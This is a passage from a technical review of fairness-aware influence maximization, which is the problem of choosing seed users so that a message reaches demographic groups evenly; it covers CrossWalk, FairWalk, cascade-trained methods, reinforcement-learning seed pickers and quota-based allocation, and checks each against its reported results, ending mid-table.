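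Disparity depends heavily on the number of conservative seeds, because each one adds 0.56 percentage points to that group's reach. A proportional share would be two seeds. Counting only the seeds, a set of 0 conservatives, 31 neutrals and 9 liberals would give the same variance as a set of 4 conservatives, 28 neutrals and 8 liberals. FairWalk could therefore have increased disparity by choosing too few conservatives or too many. The increase could also be due to chance, since even random selection would often miss the proportional share by one or two seeds.

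Conservatives are also linked mostly to other groups, with about 76% of their links going outside their own, compared with 45% for liberals and 20% for neutrals. CrossWalk's α of 0.5 would make walks leave a typical conservative's group less often than ordinary walks do, so its lower disparity is unlikely to come from connecting isolated conservatives to other groups.

### Other walks and greedy selection

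CrossWalk can also reweight node2vec walks. Khajehnejad and colleagues tested this on Rice, with α = 0.5 and p = 4, against FairWalk, which was designed for node2vec. CrossWalk again reduced disparity more.

They also used the new weights without any embedding, by running greedy selection on a network with altered activation probabilities. If the original probability of a link is τ, the new one is

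$$\tau'_{vu} = \tau_{vu}\,\frac{w'_{vu}}{\max_{z} w'_{vz}},$$

where z ranges over v's neighbours. The link with the largest new weight keeps its original probability, and every other link gets a lower one if the links started out equal. On Rice, with α = 0.4 and p = 1, this narrowed the gap between the age groups when the resulting seeds spread the message over the original network.

Khajehnejad and colleagues attribute this to greedy selection favoring people near the boundary. A rough calculation for the average student, with equal boundary scores, suggests another reason. In the original network, an older student who has the message passes it to about 0.48 people and a younger one to 0.29. With the altered probabilities, these figures fall to 0.13 and 0.18. Younger students now look like better spreaders, so greedy selection would tend to choose more of them.

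This experiment weakens the case for embeddings, because the same reweighting narrows the gap without them. But greedy selection's guarantee of 1 − 1/e applies only to reach in the altered network.

### Tuning α and p

Khajehnejad and colleagues tested the two parameters on the two-group graphs described earlier, varying the link probability between the groups. On each graph they tried α at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and p at 2, 5 and 8. CrossWalk helped most on graphs with few links between the groups, where greedy selection also left the most disparity. Values of p above 2 could make the spread considerably fairer.

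With more links between the groups, α had to be larger. At between-group probabilities of 0.01 and 0.015, no value of p made up for an α of 0.1. The text of the paper gives this α as 1, which is outside the allowed range, but the chart in the first version labels it 0.1. The reason is clear from how often an ordinary walk crosses in these graphs:

| Between-group link probability | Smaller group's links that go outside | Larger group's links that go outside |
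|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9% | 2% |
| 0.005 | 32% | 8% |
| 0.01 | 48% | 15% |
| 0.015 | 58% | 21% |

At 0.01, setting α to 0.1 cuts the rate at which walks leave the smaller group from about 48% to about 10%, separating groups that an ordinary walk would have mixed. At 0.015, DeepWalk seeds were fair without correction, so a poorly chosen α can create a disparity.

A planner can avoid this by calculating each group's share of outside links and choosing an α above the largest share. But this only sets a minimum, and finding the α that would equalize reach requires simulating cascades for several values. Those simulations take away some of the speed gained by choosing seeds on an embedding.

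### Attempts to reproduce the results

Independent teams that repeated the experiments reached somewhat different conclusions. *[Re] CrossWalk*, which rewrote the code from scratch, only partly reproduced the influence maximization results. It also partly reproduced the results for node classification, which predicts an attribute of each person, but did not reproduce the fairness claim for predicting missing links. It fully reproduced the claim that CrossWalk preserves the necessary structure of the network.

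*Reproducibility study of the Fairness-enhanced Node Representation Learning* is more favorable to CrossWalk. Its results agreed with the original ones, and it concludes that CrossWalk reduces disparity. But it notes that the randomness of the walks makes it hard to measure how closely the two sets of results match. The same randomness makes small differences between methods uncertain in the original influence maximization results, which average only five runs per embedding method.

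*[Re] CrossWalk* found the necessary parameters in the CrossWalk paper, while the other study found that important ones were missing. Both had trouble with the published code and describe gaps in it. The direction of CrossWalk's effect therefore has some independent support, but its size is less certain.

### Later benchmarks tested classification

*A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ten methods on seven networks. The task was sorting people into two classes, such as good and bad credit risks, so the results are about predictions, not the spread of messages. FairWalk and CrossWalk were among the best methods at giving both groups positive predictions at similar rates. FairWalk's gap was smaller than CrossWalk's on five of the seven networks, although some of these differences were well within the variation between runs.

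On one of the two large samples from the social network Pokec, DeepWalk had a gap between groups of 5.5 percentage points and an accuracy of 67%. CrossWalk had 1.8 points and 59%, and FairWalk had 0.6 points and 65%. Accuracy here is the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. On a network of German credit applicants, CrossWalk's gap was only 0.35 points, but its accuracy was 51%, barely better than guessing. Guessing produces little gap between groups, just as a message that reaches almost nobody produces little disparity.

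FairWalk's good results here are consistent with its poor result on Twitter. A classifier uses the position of every point, while k-medoids picks 40 people from the embedding, and a small shift in the points can change which members of a small group it picks. The closest thing to a later test on seeds is the 2023 comparison by Feng and colleagues on Weibo and Digg, where CrossWalk's reach and fairness were both unstable.

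In *Fairness Through Controlled (Un)Awareness in Node Embeddings*, Vetter, Forth and colleagues (2024) examined more closely how α and p affect the embedding. They took nine parts of the Pokec network, with 2,504 to 49,222 users each, and grouped users by where they lived. They measured how well a classifier, given half of all users' locations, could recover a user's location from the embedding. With α = 0.99 and p = 15, location was harder to recover than from an ordinary node2vec embedding. With α = 0.01 and p = 1, it was easier, which confirms that a low α can separate groups.

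The strong setting tended to make accuracy more unequal between locations, because users from small groups became almost impossible to classify. Mixing the groups is meant to make membership hard to recover, so this is not in itself a failure for choosing seeds. The loss of other information is more worrying. When Vetter and colleagues used the same embeddings to predict age, no setting of CrossWalk beat node2vec, and the strong and weak settings both did worse. At p = 15, a neighbour whose boundary score is 10% higher than another's is about four times as likely to be the next step, so the walks keep visiting the same few people and record less about everyone else.

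The strong setting mixed groups from nearby places, but no setting mixed groups that were far apart. Vetter and colleagues suggest that distant groups may have had too few links between them for the walks to cross. CrossWalk can send walks over existing links more often but cannot make up for missing ones, so it may fail for the most isolated groups, which are also the least likely to receive a message from outside.

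## Does it help to train on past cascades or on a fairness reward?

The embeddings in the last two sections describe who is linked to whom and are trained without cascades. Some newer methods train on who receives a message. Feng and colleagues (2023) learn from records of which users joined past cascades, while DQ4FairIM (2025) trains a program to pick seeds by rewarding it when the worst-reached group gains. Records of past cascades seem to help find seeds with a wide reach. The evidence that these methods improve fairness is weaker, because some measured gains may only reflect audience size and others amount to less than one person.

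### Describing people by whose messages reach them

Information access embeddings are halfway between these approaches, because they start from the links but run cascades along them. Beilinson, Ulzii-Orshikh and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering via Information Access in a Network*, describe person j by the list

$$s(j) = (p_{1j}, p_{2j}, \dots, p_{nj}),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that person i receives a message that starts with person j alone. If every link works equally well in both directions, $p_{ij} = p_{ji}$, so the list also gives j's chances of hearing from each other person.

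In the six-person network with an activation probability of one half, person 3's list is (0.63, 0.63, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Before rounding, these numbers add up to 3.25, which is person 3's expected reach as the only seed. Unlike a list of neighbours, the embedding therefore depends on the activation probability and records how far each person's message travels.

Beilinson and colleagues used the lists to group people, not to choose seeds, and found that people in the same cluster tended to be similar in outside measures of access, such as citation counts for computer scientists. But the k-medoids formula can also choose seeds from the lists. In the six-person network with two seeds, it picks persons 1 and 4, the pair with the largest total reach, whereas with plain adjacency rows it picked persons 1 and 5. The triangle group's reach rises from 79% to 83% and the chain group's from 66% to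 67%, which widens the gap from 13 points to 17. A more accurate picture of the cascade therefore doesn't necessarily make the spread more even.

Calculating the lists takes a lot of computation. Beilinson and colleagues simulated 10,000 cascades from each person, and the full table for their largest network, 391,642 authors on Google Scholar, would have about 153 billion entries. For large networks, they shortened each list to the chances of hearing from a few people, chosen at random or for their central position. Bashardoust and colleagues reuse the lists in their work on adding links, and also rely on simulation. An embedding of this kind lacks the main advantage of clustering, which is that clustering needs no simulated cascades.

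### Learning from past cascades

Feng and colleagues avoid simulation by using past cascades. Their data record who started each cascade and when each participant joined. Only the people who started cascades, whom they call influencers, can become seeds.

A neural network takes an influencer as input and predicts who will join that influencer's cascades. It first turns the influencer into a vector of 50 numbers, then compares this vector with one for each user. After training, the product of influencer u's vector and user v's vector gives a diffusion probability, the chance that v appears in a cascade that u starts. The length of an influencer's vector serves as an estimate of how many people the influencer reaches:

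$$\lambda_u = |V| \, \frac{\lVert \theta_u \rVert}{\sum_{u'} \lVert \theta_{u'} \rVert},$$

where $\theta_u$ is the vector of influencer u and |V| is the number of users. This formula divides the users among the influencers in proportion to vector length, so it ranks influencers by reach but does not forecast a number independently for each.

This basic design comes from IMINFECTOR, the method in *Multi-task Learning for Influence Estimation and Maximization*. Feng and colleagues add fairness to it in two ways. Both use the score described earlier, which equals 1 when all groups have the same reach. They calculate the score for each influencer from their past cascades.

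**Fairness-based participant sampling (FPS)** shrinks the training data of influencers with uneven audiences. It samples participants from each cascade with probability inversely proportional to how long they took to join, because quick responses are more likely to reflect real influence. If three people joined after one, two and four hours, their probabilities are 57%, 29% and 14%. The number of participants it keeps is the size of the cascade times the influencer's score, so a cascade of 100 participants gives 70 training examples if the score is 0.7.

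An influencer with fewer examples should end up with a shorter vector and a lower estimated reach. FPS therefore treats an uneven audience like a smaller one. It drops participants regardless of their group, so the training examples still come mostly from whichever group dominated the cascade. The penalty is also mild for gender, because the score for two groups is never below 0.54.

**Fairness as context (FAC)** keeps the sampling by response time but replaces the penalty with a second network that predicts the influencer's fairness score. The two networks share their first layer, which holds the influencers' vectors, so training fits these vectors to predict both who joins and how even the audience is. If influencers with even audiences also tend to have many participants, FAC can use this correlation through the shared layer, which FPS cannot do.

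### How the fair-greedy step weighs reach and fairness

Feng and colleagues then choose seeds with a greedy rule. For each influencer u, the rule takes the $\lambda_u$ users with the highest diffusion probabilities among those whom no chosen seed already covers. The sum of these probabilities is the influencer's expected contribution. After rescaling the contributions to the same range as the fairness scores, the rule ranks influencers by

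$$(1-\alpha)\,\Omega_u + \alpha F_u,$$

where $\Omega_u$ is the rescaled contribution and $F_u$ is the fairness score. It picks the top influencer, removes the users that influencer covers, and repeats.

In the experiments, α is 0.2. Suppose one influencer has a contribution of 0.90 and a fairness score of 0.60, and another has 0.80 and 0.95. The first has the higher combined score at α = 0.2 (0.84 to 0.83), but the second does at α = 0.3 (0.85 to 0.81).

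The rule scores each influencer separately, although the combined audience of the seed set is what matters. Suppose there are as many women as men, one influencer reaches 90 women and 10 men, and another reaches 10 women and 90 men. Together they would reach 100 women and 100 men if their audiences don't overlap. But each scores 0.62, so the rule ranks them below influencers with mixed audiences, even when the pair would reach more people just as evenly.

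The published algorithm also appears to contain an error. It rescales the contributions only once, before choosing any seeds, and later compares raw sums with rescaled ones. Since a raw sum over dozens of users will usually exceed 1, almost any influencer whose contribution the algorithm recomputes would stay at the top. As written, the algorithm would take the k best influencers from the initial ranking and ignore overlap between their audiences. The paper's text describes the rescaling as part of every comparison, so the code may be correct.

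### The Weibo and Digg tests

Feng and colleagues tested the methods on data from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform, and Digg, a site where users share stories and vote on them.

| | Weibo | Digg |
|---|---|---|
| Influencers (possible seeds) | 19,698 | 532 |
| Users they might reach | 1.17 million | 336,000 |
| Links between users | 226 million | 2.6 million |
| Posts | 62,087 | 3,553 |
| Median cascade | 50 | 528 |
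| Largest cascade | 35,986 | 24,099 |
| Sensitive attributes | gender, region (36) | gender, age (6 groups) |

The Weibo attributes come from user profiles. Feng and colleagues assigned the Digg users' ages at random, as they did their genders.

They trained on the earliest 60% of cascades, used the next 20% for validation and tested on the last 20%. Reach is the number of different users who took part in test cascades that the chosen seeds started. This measure avoids the assumptions of the independent cascade model, but it combines responses to many posts, so it is not the reach of one message and it favors influencers who post often.

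The methods designed for fairness on graphs were too slow for the full data, so Feng and colleagues compared FPS and FAC with them on samples of a few thousand users, where most of these methods still took hours. The baselines included CrossWalk, the adversarial embedding, the welfare-function method of Rahmattalabi and colleagues, the integer program of Farnadi and colleagues, and several maximin algorithms. FPS and FAC generally reached more people than all the baselines. Their fairness scores were consistently among the best, except for gender on Weibo, where every method scored close to 1.

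The difference in reach is due more to the data than to the embeddings. FPS and FAC were trained on earlier cascades from the same influencers, while the graph baselines used only links, with link strengths derived from how many links people had. Data on who drew large audiences in the past should help a method predict who will draw them in the future.

The experiments on the full data compared FPS and FAC with three methods that also use past cascades but ignore fairness: IMINFECTOR, its predecessor CELFIE, and a rule that ranks influencers by average cascade size. FPS and FAC scored higher on fairness, again except for gender on Weibo, and their reach was among the highest. Since all these methods used the same kind of data, this is better evidence that adding fairness reduces reach only slightly. Combining FPS and FAC did not reliably improve on either alone.

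### Why wide spread tends to look fair

IMINFECTOR did reasonably well on fairness, although it wasn't designed for it. Feng and colleagues suggest that the larger an influencer's audience, the more closely its makeup matches that of the whole population. They describe gender fairness on Weibo as "effortless" when spread is wide.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an audience of m people forms without regard to group, and there are c groups of equal size. Chance alone then produces a coefficient of variation (CV) of about

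$$CV \approx \sqrt{\frac{c-1}{m}}.$$

Converting this to the fairness score gives the following values for an audience with no bias at all:

| Audience | Gender (2 groups) | Region (36) | Gender and region (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The median cascade size on Weibo is 50. An influencer with an unbiased audience of 50 would have a fairness score of only 0.60 for region, and even less in reality because regions differ in size. The score is therefore lower for small audiences as well as biased ones, so part of the correlation between reach and fairness comes from how the score is calculated.

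The Digg results are the hardest to interpret because the user attributes there are random, so no influencer attracts men or older users for any systematic reason. An influencer can have a low score only because the audience is small or because the same regular participants happen to be unbalanced in gender or age. The Digg test can therefore show that the methods favor influencers with high scores, but not that they find seeds who reach a socially separate group.

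A larger audience doesn't correct a real bias. If a network has equal numbers of women and men, an audience that is three-quarters women scores about 0.76 whether it has 500 members or 50,000. In the stochastic block graphs described earlier, where most links stay within a group, maximizing total reach makes the spread less even. In Weibo's gender data, greater reach went with a more even spread because cascades there were close to balanced from the start.

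### Making gender unbalanced

Feng and colleagues therefore created a gender imbalance in the Weibo data. They picked half of the influencers at random and relabeled a random half of the men in each one's cascades as women. This made the population about 25% male and 75% female and gave some influencers far more uneven audiences than others.

After this change, the fairness gap between their methods and those that ignore fairness widened, particularly for IMINFECTOR. Their methods also clearly outperformed the graph baselines on the sampled data. This is the best evidence that FPS and FAC can detect uneven audiences, because the change separates fairness from reach. But the test makes unevenness a fixed property of each influencer, which is what the methods measure. It does not include the case where a group is hard to reach because few links lead to it.

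They also tested combined attributes, such as gender and region together, which gives 72 categories. Their methods led on both reach and fairness, and the original and altered Weibo data gave similar results. With this many categories, even an unbiased audience needs to be large to score well on fairness (see the calculation above), so some of the fairness lead could again reflect audience size.

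Training a separate model for every combination of attributes would take a lot of computation. Feng and colleagues tried joining the vectors from models each trained on a single attribute. On Digg, this did clearly worse than training on the combination, while on Weibo the difference was smaller.

A campaign with no record of past cascades would have to learn as it goes. *Fair Online Influence Maximization* (Wang et al., 2025) presents a method for this setting and tests it on three real networks. It also proves that the method's regret, the total shortfall from the best choices, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. The proof covers maximin, the diversity rule and welfare functions.

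### Rewarding the reach of the worst-off group

Saxena, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *DQ4FairIM*, use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. They train it on many networks so that it can later pick seeds on a new one. At each step:

- The **state** consists of the network, its groups and the seeds chosen so far.
- The **action** is to add one person to the seeds.
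- The **reward** is the increase in total reach plus φ times the increase in the lowest group reach.

Here total reach is a share of the whole network. The rewards over a full run add up to

$$R(S) = \frac{\sigma(S)}{|V|} + \varphi \min_i r_i(S).$$

With φ = 0, this is ordinary influence maximization. In the six-person network, persons 1 and 4 are the best pair by this formula when φ is below 0.5. Above 0.5, persons 3 and 5 are better, because their lowest group reach is 71%, compared with 67% for persons 1 and 4.

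Saxena and colleagues use φ = 1, so if a minority makes up 20% of the network and a smaller share of it has been reached, each extra minority member reached adds six times as much reward as a majority member. This preference is strong but weaker than the maximin rule in their problem statement, under which no gain in total reach can make up for a loss to the worst-off group.

### How the program scores a candidate

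The program needs a description of each person that works on any network. An autoencoder or DeepWalk learns points for the people in one particular network, so a new network requires new training. Structure2Vec, the method used here, learns a rule for calculating the points instead. Every person starts with a vector μ of zeros, and a fixed number of rounds then updates all the vectors together:

$$\mu_v \leftarrow \mathrm{relu}\Big(\theta_1 x_v + \theta_2 \sum_{u \in N(v)} \mu_u\Big).$$

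Here $x_v$ records whether person v is already a seed, and it can also include v's group. N(v) is the set of v's neighbours, and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. After one round, a person's vector contains only their own features. After two rounds it also reflects their neighbours' features, and each further round reaches one step further into the network. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ are the same for everyone, so the same rule can be used on a network of any size.

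Another small network combines the candidate's vector with the sum of all the vectors and outputs a Q-value. The Q-value estimates the total reward from adding the candidate now and choosing well afterwards, so selecting by Q-value, unlike greedy selection, can favor a seed that increases the reward only in combination with later ones. The vectors and Q-values change after every pick because $x_v$ changes when someone becomes a seed.

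At first the program picks seeds at random, then it increasingly picks the candidate with the highest Q-value. It stores its recent steps and repeatedly trains on random batches of them. For each stored step, the target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a} Q(\text{next state}, a),$$

the reward received plus the best estimate for what follows. The discount factor γ is 1, so later rewards count fully. Each reward comes from a small number of simulated cascades, which makes it noisy but much cheaper than the 1,000 simulations used for the final evaluation. In the published training curves, rewards rose sharply after about 300 to 400 runs and then levelled off.

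### What DQ4FairIM achieved

The synthetic networks, HBA1k and HBA10k, have 1,000 and 10,000 people, 20% of them in a minority. Unlike stochastic block graphs, they combine homophily with a preference for linking to well-connected people. Saxena and colleagues trained on 50 networks of each size and tested on ten others. They also used simulated communities of 500 people from an obesity-prevention study, and samples of 1,000 people from Facebook and Twitter, with gender as the sensitive attribute. They chose 30 seeds and set the activation probability to 0.1.

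The baselines included CELF (a faster version of greedy selection), choosing the best-connected people, CrossWalk, and PIANO, a reinforcement learning method without a fairness term. Parity seeding chooses the best-connected people from each group in proportion to the group's size. CEA is an evolutionary algorithm designed for fair spread.

DQ4FairIM had the highest reach for the worst-off group on all five datasets. The last column shows its lead as a number of people, based on group sizes that are estimated for the three datasets grouped by gender.

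| Dataset | DQ4FairIM, lowest group reach | Best baseline | Lead in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBA1k | 20.10% | 18.37% (CEA) | 3.5 |
| HBA10k | 10.10% | 10.07% (parity) | 0.6 |
| Obesity | 11.46% | 11.13% (parity) | 0.8 |
| Facebook | 83.82% | 83.81% (CrossWalk) | less than 0.1 |
| Twitter | 15.61% | 15.08% (greedy) | about 1 |

Only the HBA1k result is a sizeable improvement. Saxena and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points, so the leads on HBA10k and Facebook could be noise. These deviations come from repeated simulations with the same seed set and don't include variation between training runs. Total reach was the highest of any method on HBA1k, tied with CrossWalk on Facebook, and slightly below CEA on the other three datasets.

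Without any training, parity seeding came within one person of DQ4FairIM on two datasets. The embedding experiments lack a similar simple control, which would fix each group's number of seeds in advance. On HBA1k, however, parity seeding reached only 18.29% of the worst-off group, so DQ4FairIM can sometimes do more than balance the seeds.

The greedy baseline's results seem wrong. On the obesity networks it reached 4.4% of people, although the 30 seeds alone make up 6% of each 500-person network. Even if that figure leaves out the seeds, adding them to every method's result gives greedy selection only 58% of CEA's reach. With accurate estimates, greedy selection guarantees at least 63% of the best possible reach. It also reached fewer people than choosing the best-connected people as seeds did on HBA1k and HBA10k. CELF may have used too few simulations or chosen fewer seeds.

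The results for disparity, measured as the largest difference in reach between groups, also have a problem. On HBA1k, DQ4FairIM and CrossWalk both have a reported disparity of 1.37 points. But with a 20% minority, CrossWalk's total reach of 18.59% and lowest group reach of 16.91% imply a gap of at least 2.1 points. DQ4FairIM may therefore have lower disparity than CrossWalk.

The baselines include neither the algorithm of Tsang and colleagues, which was designed for maximin, nor a fast modern method such as IMM. IMM did better than deep reinforcement learning in the 2024 benchmark described earlier, although that benchmark did not concern fairness.

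Saxena and colleagues also raised the activation probability on HBA10k. DQ4FairIM's lead in total reach over the best baseline fell from 0.39 points at a probability of 0.15 to 0.15 points at 0.20 and 0.13 points at 0.25. This contradicts their conclusion that its advantage in reach becomes significant as the probability rises. At 0.25, five of the baselines had identical results to four decimal places, so the choice of seeds hardly mattered.

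### Transfer to larger networks

DQ4FairIM's main attraction is that it can pick seeds on a network it has not seen. After training on networks of 1,000 people, it achieved higher reach in the least-reached group than the baselines did on networks of 1,500 to 3,000. Saxena and colleagues then trained it on networks of 10,000 people and tested it on networks of 20,000 to 50,000.

| Network size | DQ4FairIM, lowest group reach | Best baseline | Lead in people |
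|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 9.20% | 9.18% | 0.8 |
| 30,000 | 8.98% | 8.97% | 0.6 |
| 40,000 | 8.82% | 8.80% | 1.6 |
| 50,000 | 8.88% | 8.71% | 17 |

The program still works on networks five times larger than those it trained on, but choosing good seeds is easy on these networks. Thirty seeds reached about 11% of 10,000 people and 10% of 50,000, so the total share reached hardly depended on the number of seeds per person. This suggests that the message spreads through a large, well-connected core that almost any sensible set of seeds can reach.

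All the larger networks also came from the same generator with the same settings. Saxena and colleagues say that a learned rule transfers only if the network's structure stays similar. A harder test would change the level of homophily or the size of the minority, since a rule learned where the minority is 20% of the network may be wrong where it is 5%. Avoiding retraining gives little advantage over parity seeding, which only has to sort people by number of links.

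### A minimum benefit for each community

*Fairness-Aware Profit Maximization using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Virdi and Banerjee, 2026) adapts this approach to marketing. Each person has a cost if chosen as a seed and a benefit if reached. Profit is the total benefit from the people reached minus the cost of the seeds. The goal is to maximize profit within a budget while giving every community at least a share τ of its possible benefit. This minimum share resembles the minimum acceptable rates that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose in place of parity.

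The method, RL4FPM, adds the lowest community share to the reward with a weight of 1, as DQ4FairIM does with reach, but does not enforce the required minimum. The lowest share can't exceed 1, while profits on one network ranged from 55,709 to 260,629. Unless the code rescales profit, the fairness term makes up less than a 50,000th of the reward on that network and would hardly affect training.

The program also has too little information to help whichever community is behind. Its input is the candidate's embedding and cost, the remaining budget and the number of seeds chosen so far. RL4FPM calculates the embedding once, before choosing any seeds, so the input doesn't identify the seeds already chosen.

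Sharma and colleagues tested RL4FPM on an email network, a network of votes among Wikipedia editors and a synthetic network, each divided into communities of 20% and 80%. Every link had an activation probability of 0.1 in the first setting, and a probability chosen at random from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 in the second. RL4FPM made more profit than all baselines at most budgets. In the first setting, its lead over the best baseline on the email network was 3% to 25% for budgets from 1,500 to 3,000. In the second, its lead on the synthetic network reached 978%.

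RL4FPM did badly at the smallest budget on both real networks. In one case it made 66% less profit than parity seeding, and in another it made 90% less than simple PageRank, which ranks people by their links to other important people. It was also up to 37.6 times slower than the baselines. Sharma and colleagues report profit, seed numbers and running time but not the lowest community share, so the tests do not show whether RL4FPM is fair.

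### Contrastive learning and graph attention

*FairGCL* (Dam, Roy and Mitra, 2026) applies graph contrastive learning to fair influence maximization. Contrastive learning generally trains an embedding to place altered versions of the same item close together and different items far apart. Dam, Roy and Mitra presented the method at the ACM Web Science Conference in May 2026.

*Opinion Maximization Based on Fairness in Social Networks* (Zhai, Han et al., 2025) studies how opinions about a product spread. Each person has an opinion between −1 and 1, and the goal is to maximize the sum of opinions among people who adopt the message. People who do not adopt it can still change their opinion after contact with someone who has.

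Their method, OMBF, uses a graph attention network, which builds each person's vector from the neighbours' vectors and learns how much weight to give each neighbour. They train this network to predict which of two groups a person belongs to, which is the information adversarial embedding tries to remove. For each person, the method then lists the people with the most similar vectors, and those who appear on the most lists become candidates. This is similar to the 2020 method of Keikha and colleagues. OMBF picks minority candidates as seeds until it meets a fairness threshold, then fills the remaining places from the majority.

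Fairness here means something different from an even spread:

$$\text{fairness} = \frac{\sum_{v \in \text{minority}} (o_v - s_v)}{\sum_{v \in \text{minority}} |s_v|},$$

where $s_v$ is a person's opinion before the campaign and $o_v$ the opinion after it. The majority does not appear in the formula, so the value can rise while the minority falls further behind.

Zhai and colleagues compared OMBF with five baselines, including the adversarial embedding, on the Rice network, a simulated community, a network of research papers and a Twitter network. OMBF produced more total positive opinion at almost every budget. It also usually had the highest fairness value, although another learned method did slightly better on Twitter. Greedy selection produced slightly more positive opinion than OMBF but took much longer.

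Removing the fairness requirement lowered the minority's value at 28 seeds from 0.21 to 0.05 on Rice and from 0.12 to 0.08 in the simulated community. The stated threshold, 0.001 for both, cannot explain these drops, because the seeds chosen without the requirement already exceeded it many times over.

The choice of minority is also doubtful. In the simulated community, the paper names people of normal weight as the minority in one place and overweight people in another. In the Twitter network, it treats politically neutral users as the minority, but they were 73% of users in the version that Khajehnejad and colleagues used for CrossWalk. The fairness value for Twitter may therefore measure how well the campaign served the largest group.

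## How do methods that work directly on the graph compare, and what does fairness cost?

Some methods for fair seed selection need neither an embedding nor training. They use the links, each person's group and, in most cases, a model of the spread. The simplest method gives each group its share of the seeds. The embedding experiments did not include this as a control. Other methods choose seeds based on how well the spread reaches each group. Most of these methods narrow the gap between groups, but they reduce total reach by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half.

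### Equal shares of seeds can leave a gap

Du and colleagues illustrate the problem with the network described earlier, where one group is a triangle and the other is a linked pair plus an isolated person. Each seed gains one unit of benefit and gives one to each neighbour. With one seed in each group, everyone in the triangle benefits, so the average outcome there is 1. The best seed in the other group benefits only the pair, so the average there is 2/3. Adding the isolated person as a seed would make the averages equal, but then two-thirds of that group would be seeds, compared with one-third of the triangle.

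For seeds chosen without regard to the links, Du and colleagues split the expected gap between groups A and B into two terms:

$$\text{expected gap} = \kappa_1\,\delta + \kappa_2\,\pi_B.$$

Here the gap is group A's average outcome minus group B's, $\pi_B$ is the share of B's members who are seeds, and δ is A's seed share minus B's. The first term comes from unequal seed shares and the second from the structure of the network. For two groups of m people each,

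$$\kappa_1 = \beta + \gamma\,[(m-1)p_A - mq], \qquad \kappa_2 = \gamma\,(m-1)(p_A - p_B),$$

where β is a seed's own gain, γ is the gain for each of its neighbours, p is the link probability within a group and q is the link probability between groups. With equal seed shares, only the second term remains, which is the leftover gap given earlier.

The main synthetic graphs in the paper have two groups of 500, with link probabilities of 0.06 in one group, 0.02 in the other and 0.005 between them. Each seed gains 1 unit and each of its neighbours gains 0.3. With 100 seeds split equally, the formula gives average outcomes of 1.07 in the denser group and 0.47 in the sparser one. Placing 26 seeds in the denser group and 74 in the sparser one closes the gap, with both groups averaging 0.63. The total outcome falls by 19%, because the denser group loses much more than the sparser one gains.

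A planner may be willing to let seed shares differ, but only by some limit τ. The smallest expected gap is then

$$\max\Big\{0,\; \kappa_2\frac{k}{n} - \Big|\kappa_1 - \frac{\kappa_2}{2}\Big|\,\tau\Big\},$$

where k is the number of seeds and n the number of people, for values of τ that the budget allows. In these graphs, that is about 0.60 − 6.2τ. A limit of five percentage points leaves a gap of 0.29, and closing the gap takes nearly ten points. Simulations with randomly chosen seeds gave gaps of 0.586 with equal shares and 0.291 with the five-point limit, close to the predictions.

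Dividing the budget in proportion to group size can be less fair than ignoring groups. In 2023, Becker and colleagues tested this division on a network of messages between students at the University of California, Irvine. They chose the best seeds for each group within its share of the budget, and influence spread less evenly than with ordinary greedy selection.

### Choosing seeds within a quota

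A planner who can see the links can do better than the formula, because members of the same group differ in how much they would help each group as seeds. Decoupled Procedural Allocation (DPA), the method of Du and colleagues, uses these differences:

1. For each person, calculate how much they would add to each group's average outcome as a seed, and take the difference. The gap for any seed set is the sum of its seeds' differences.
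2. For each permitted split of seeds between the groups, add up the smallest and the largest differences available. These sums bound the possible gaps, so DPA can rule out splits that cannot bring the gap close to zero.
3. For each remaining split, start with the best-connected people in each group, then give increasing weight to the differences until the gap is close to zero.
4. Swap seeds within each group to narrow the gap further or raise the total.
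5. Of the seed sets whose gap is within the tolerance, keep the one with the highest total.

The third step also gives an upper bound on the total that any seed set with a gap that small could achieve. On the small test graphs, DPA's totals were within 0.41% of the best possible.

The table shows results with 10% of people as seeds. DPA's seed shares could differ by up to ten percentage points.

| Graph | Gap, best-connected people | Gap, equal seed shares | Gap, DPA | Total lost by DPA compared with best-connected people |
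|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-group stochastic block | 2.23 | 0.73 | 0.0003 | 34% |
| Two joined graphs with a few highly connected people | 1.06 | 0.57 | 0.0003 | 34% |
| BlogCatalog, two communities | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.0003 | 0.4% |
| Flickr, two communities | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.0001 | 4% |

DPA's lead over other recent methods is small in practice. LP-Greedy, which uses linear programming, left gaps of 0.004 to 0.010 on these graphs and reached almost the same totals, though it exceeded the limit on seed shares on the second graph.

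Part of DPA's success comes from making the better-off group worse off. With equal seed shares on the second graph, closing the gap cut the total by about a third. The reported figures imply that the better-linked group's average fell from about 0.93 to 0.43, while the other group's rose only from 0.36 to 0.43. When the number of seeds in each group is fixed, the main way to close a large gap is to choose less useful seeds in the better-off group. This comes close to the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize. Allowing a ten-point difference in seed shares is less wasteful, because both groups then average about 0.48.

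The largest test used the social network Pokec, with 1,632,636 users grouped by gender and 1% of them as seeds. Choosing the best-connected users as seeds, with seed shares as equal as possible, left a gap of 0.100 in the modelled outcomes. DPA reduced the gap to 0.00000024 and kept 99.14% of the total outcome. The initial gap was fairly small, at about 13% of the average outcome. This percentage is inferred from the results for random seeds. A random user has about 27 neighbours and would add about 9.2 units as a seed, and random seeds achieved only 12% of the total of the best-connected ones, so the best-connected seeds must have produced roughly 0.76 units per user.

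Requiring exactly equal averages would have reduced the total much more. The numbers of men and women have no common factor, so with these gains the two averages can be equal only at multiples of 0.1. That would limit the total to 91.4% of what the best-connected users achieve. Allowing a difference between the averages that is too small to matter avoids most of this loss.

### What happens when the message travels further

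These near-zero gaps come from a model in which the benefit stops at a seed's neighbours. Du and colleagues also ran independent cascades, but they used the best-connected people in each group as seeds instead of the seeds DPA would choose. They compared the smallest gap they could achieve when seed shares were nearly equal with the smallest gap when the shares could differ freely.

| Graph | Activation probability 0.05, nearly equal shares | 0.05, unequal shares allowed | 0.01, nearly equal shares |
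|---|---|---|---|
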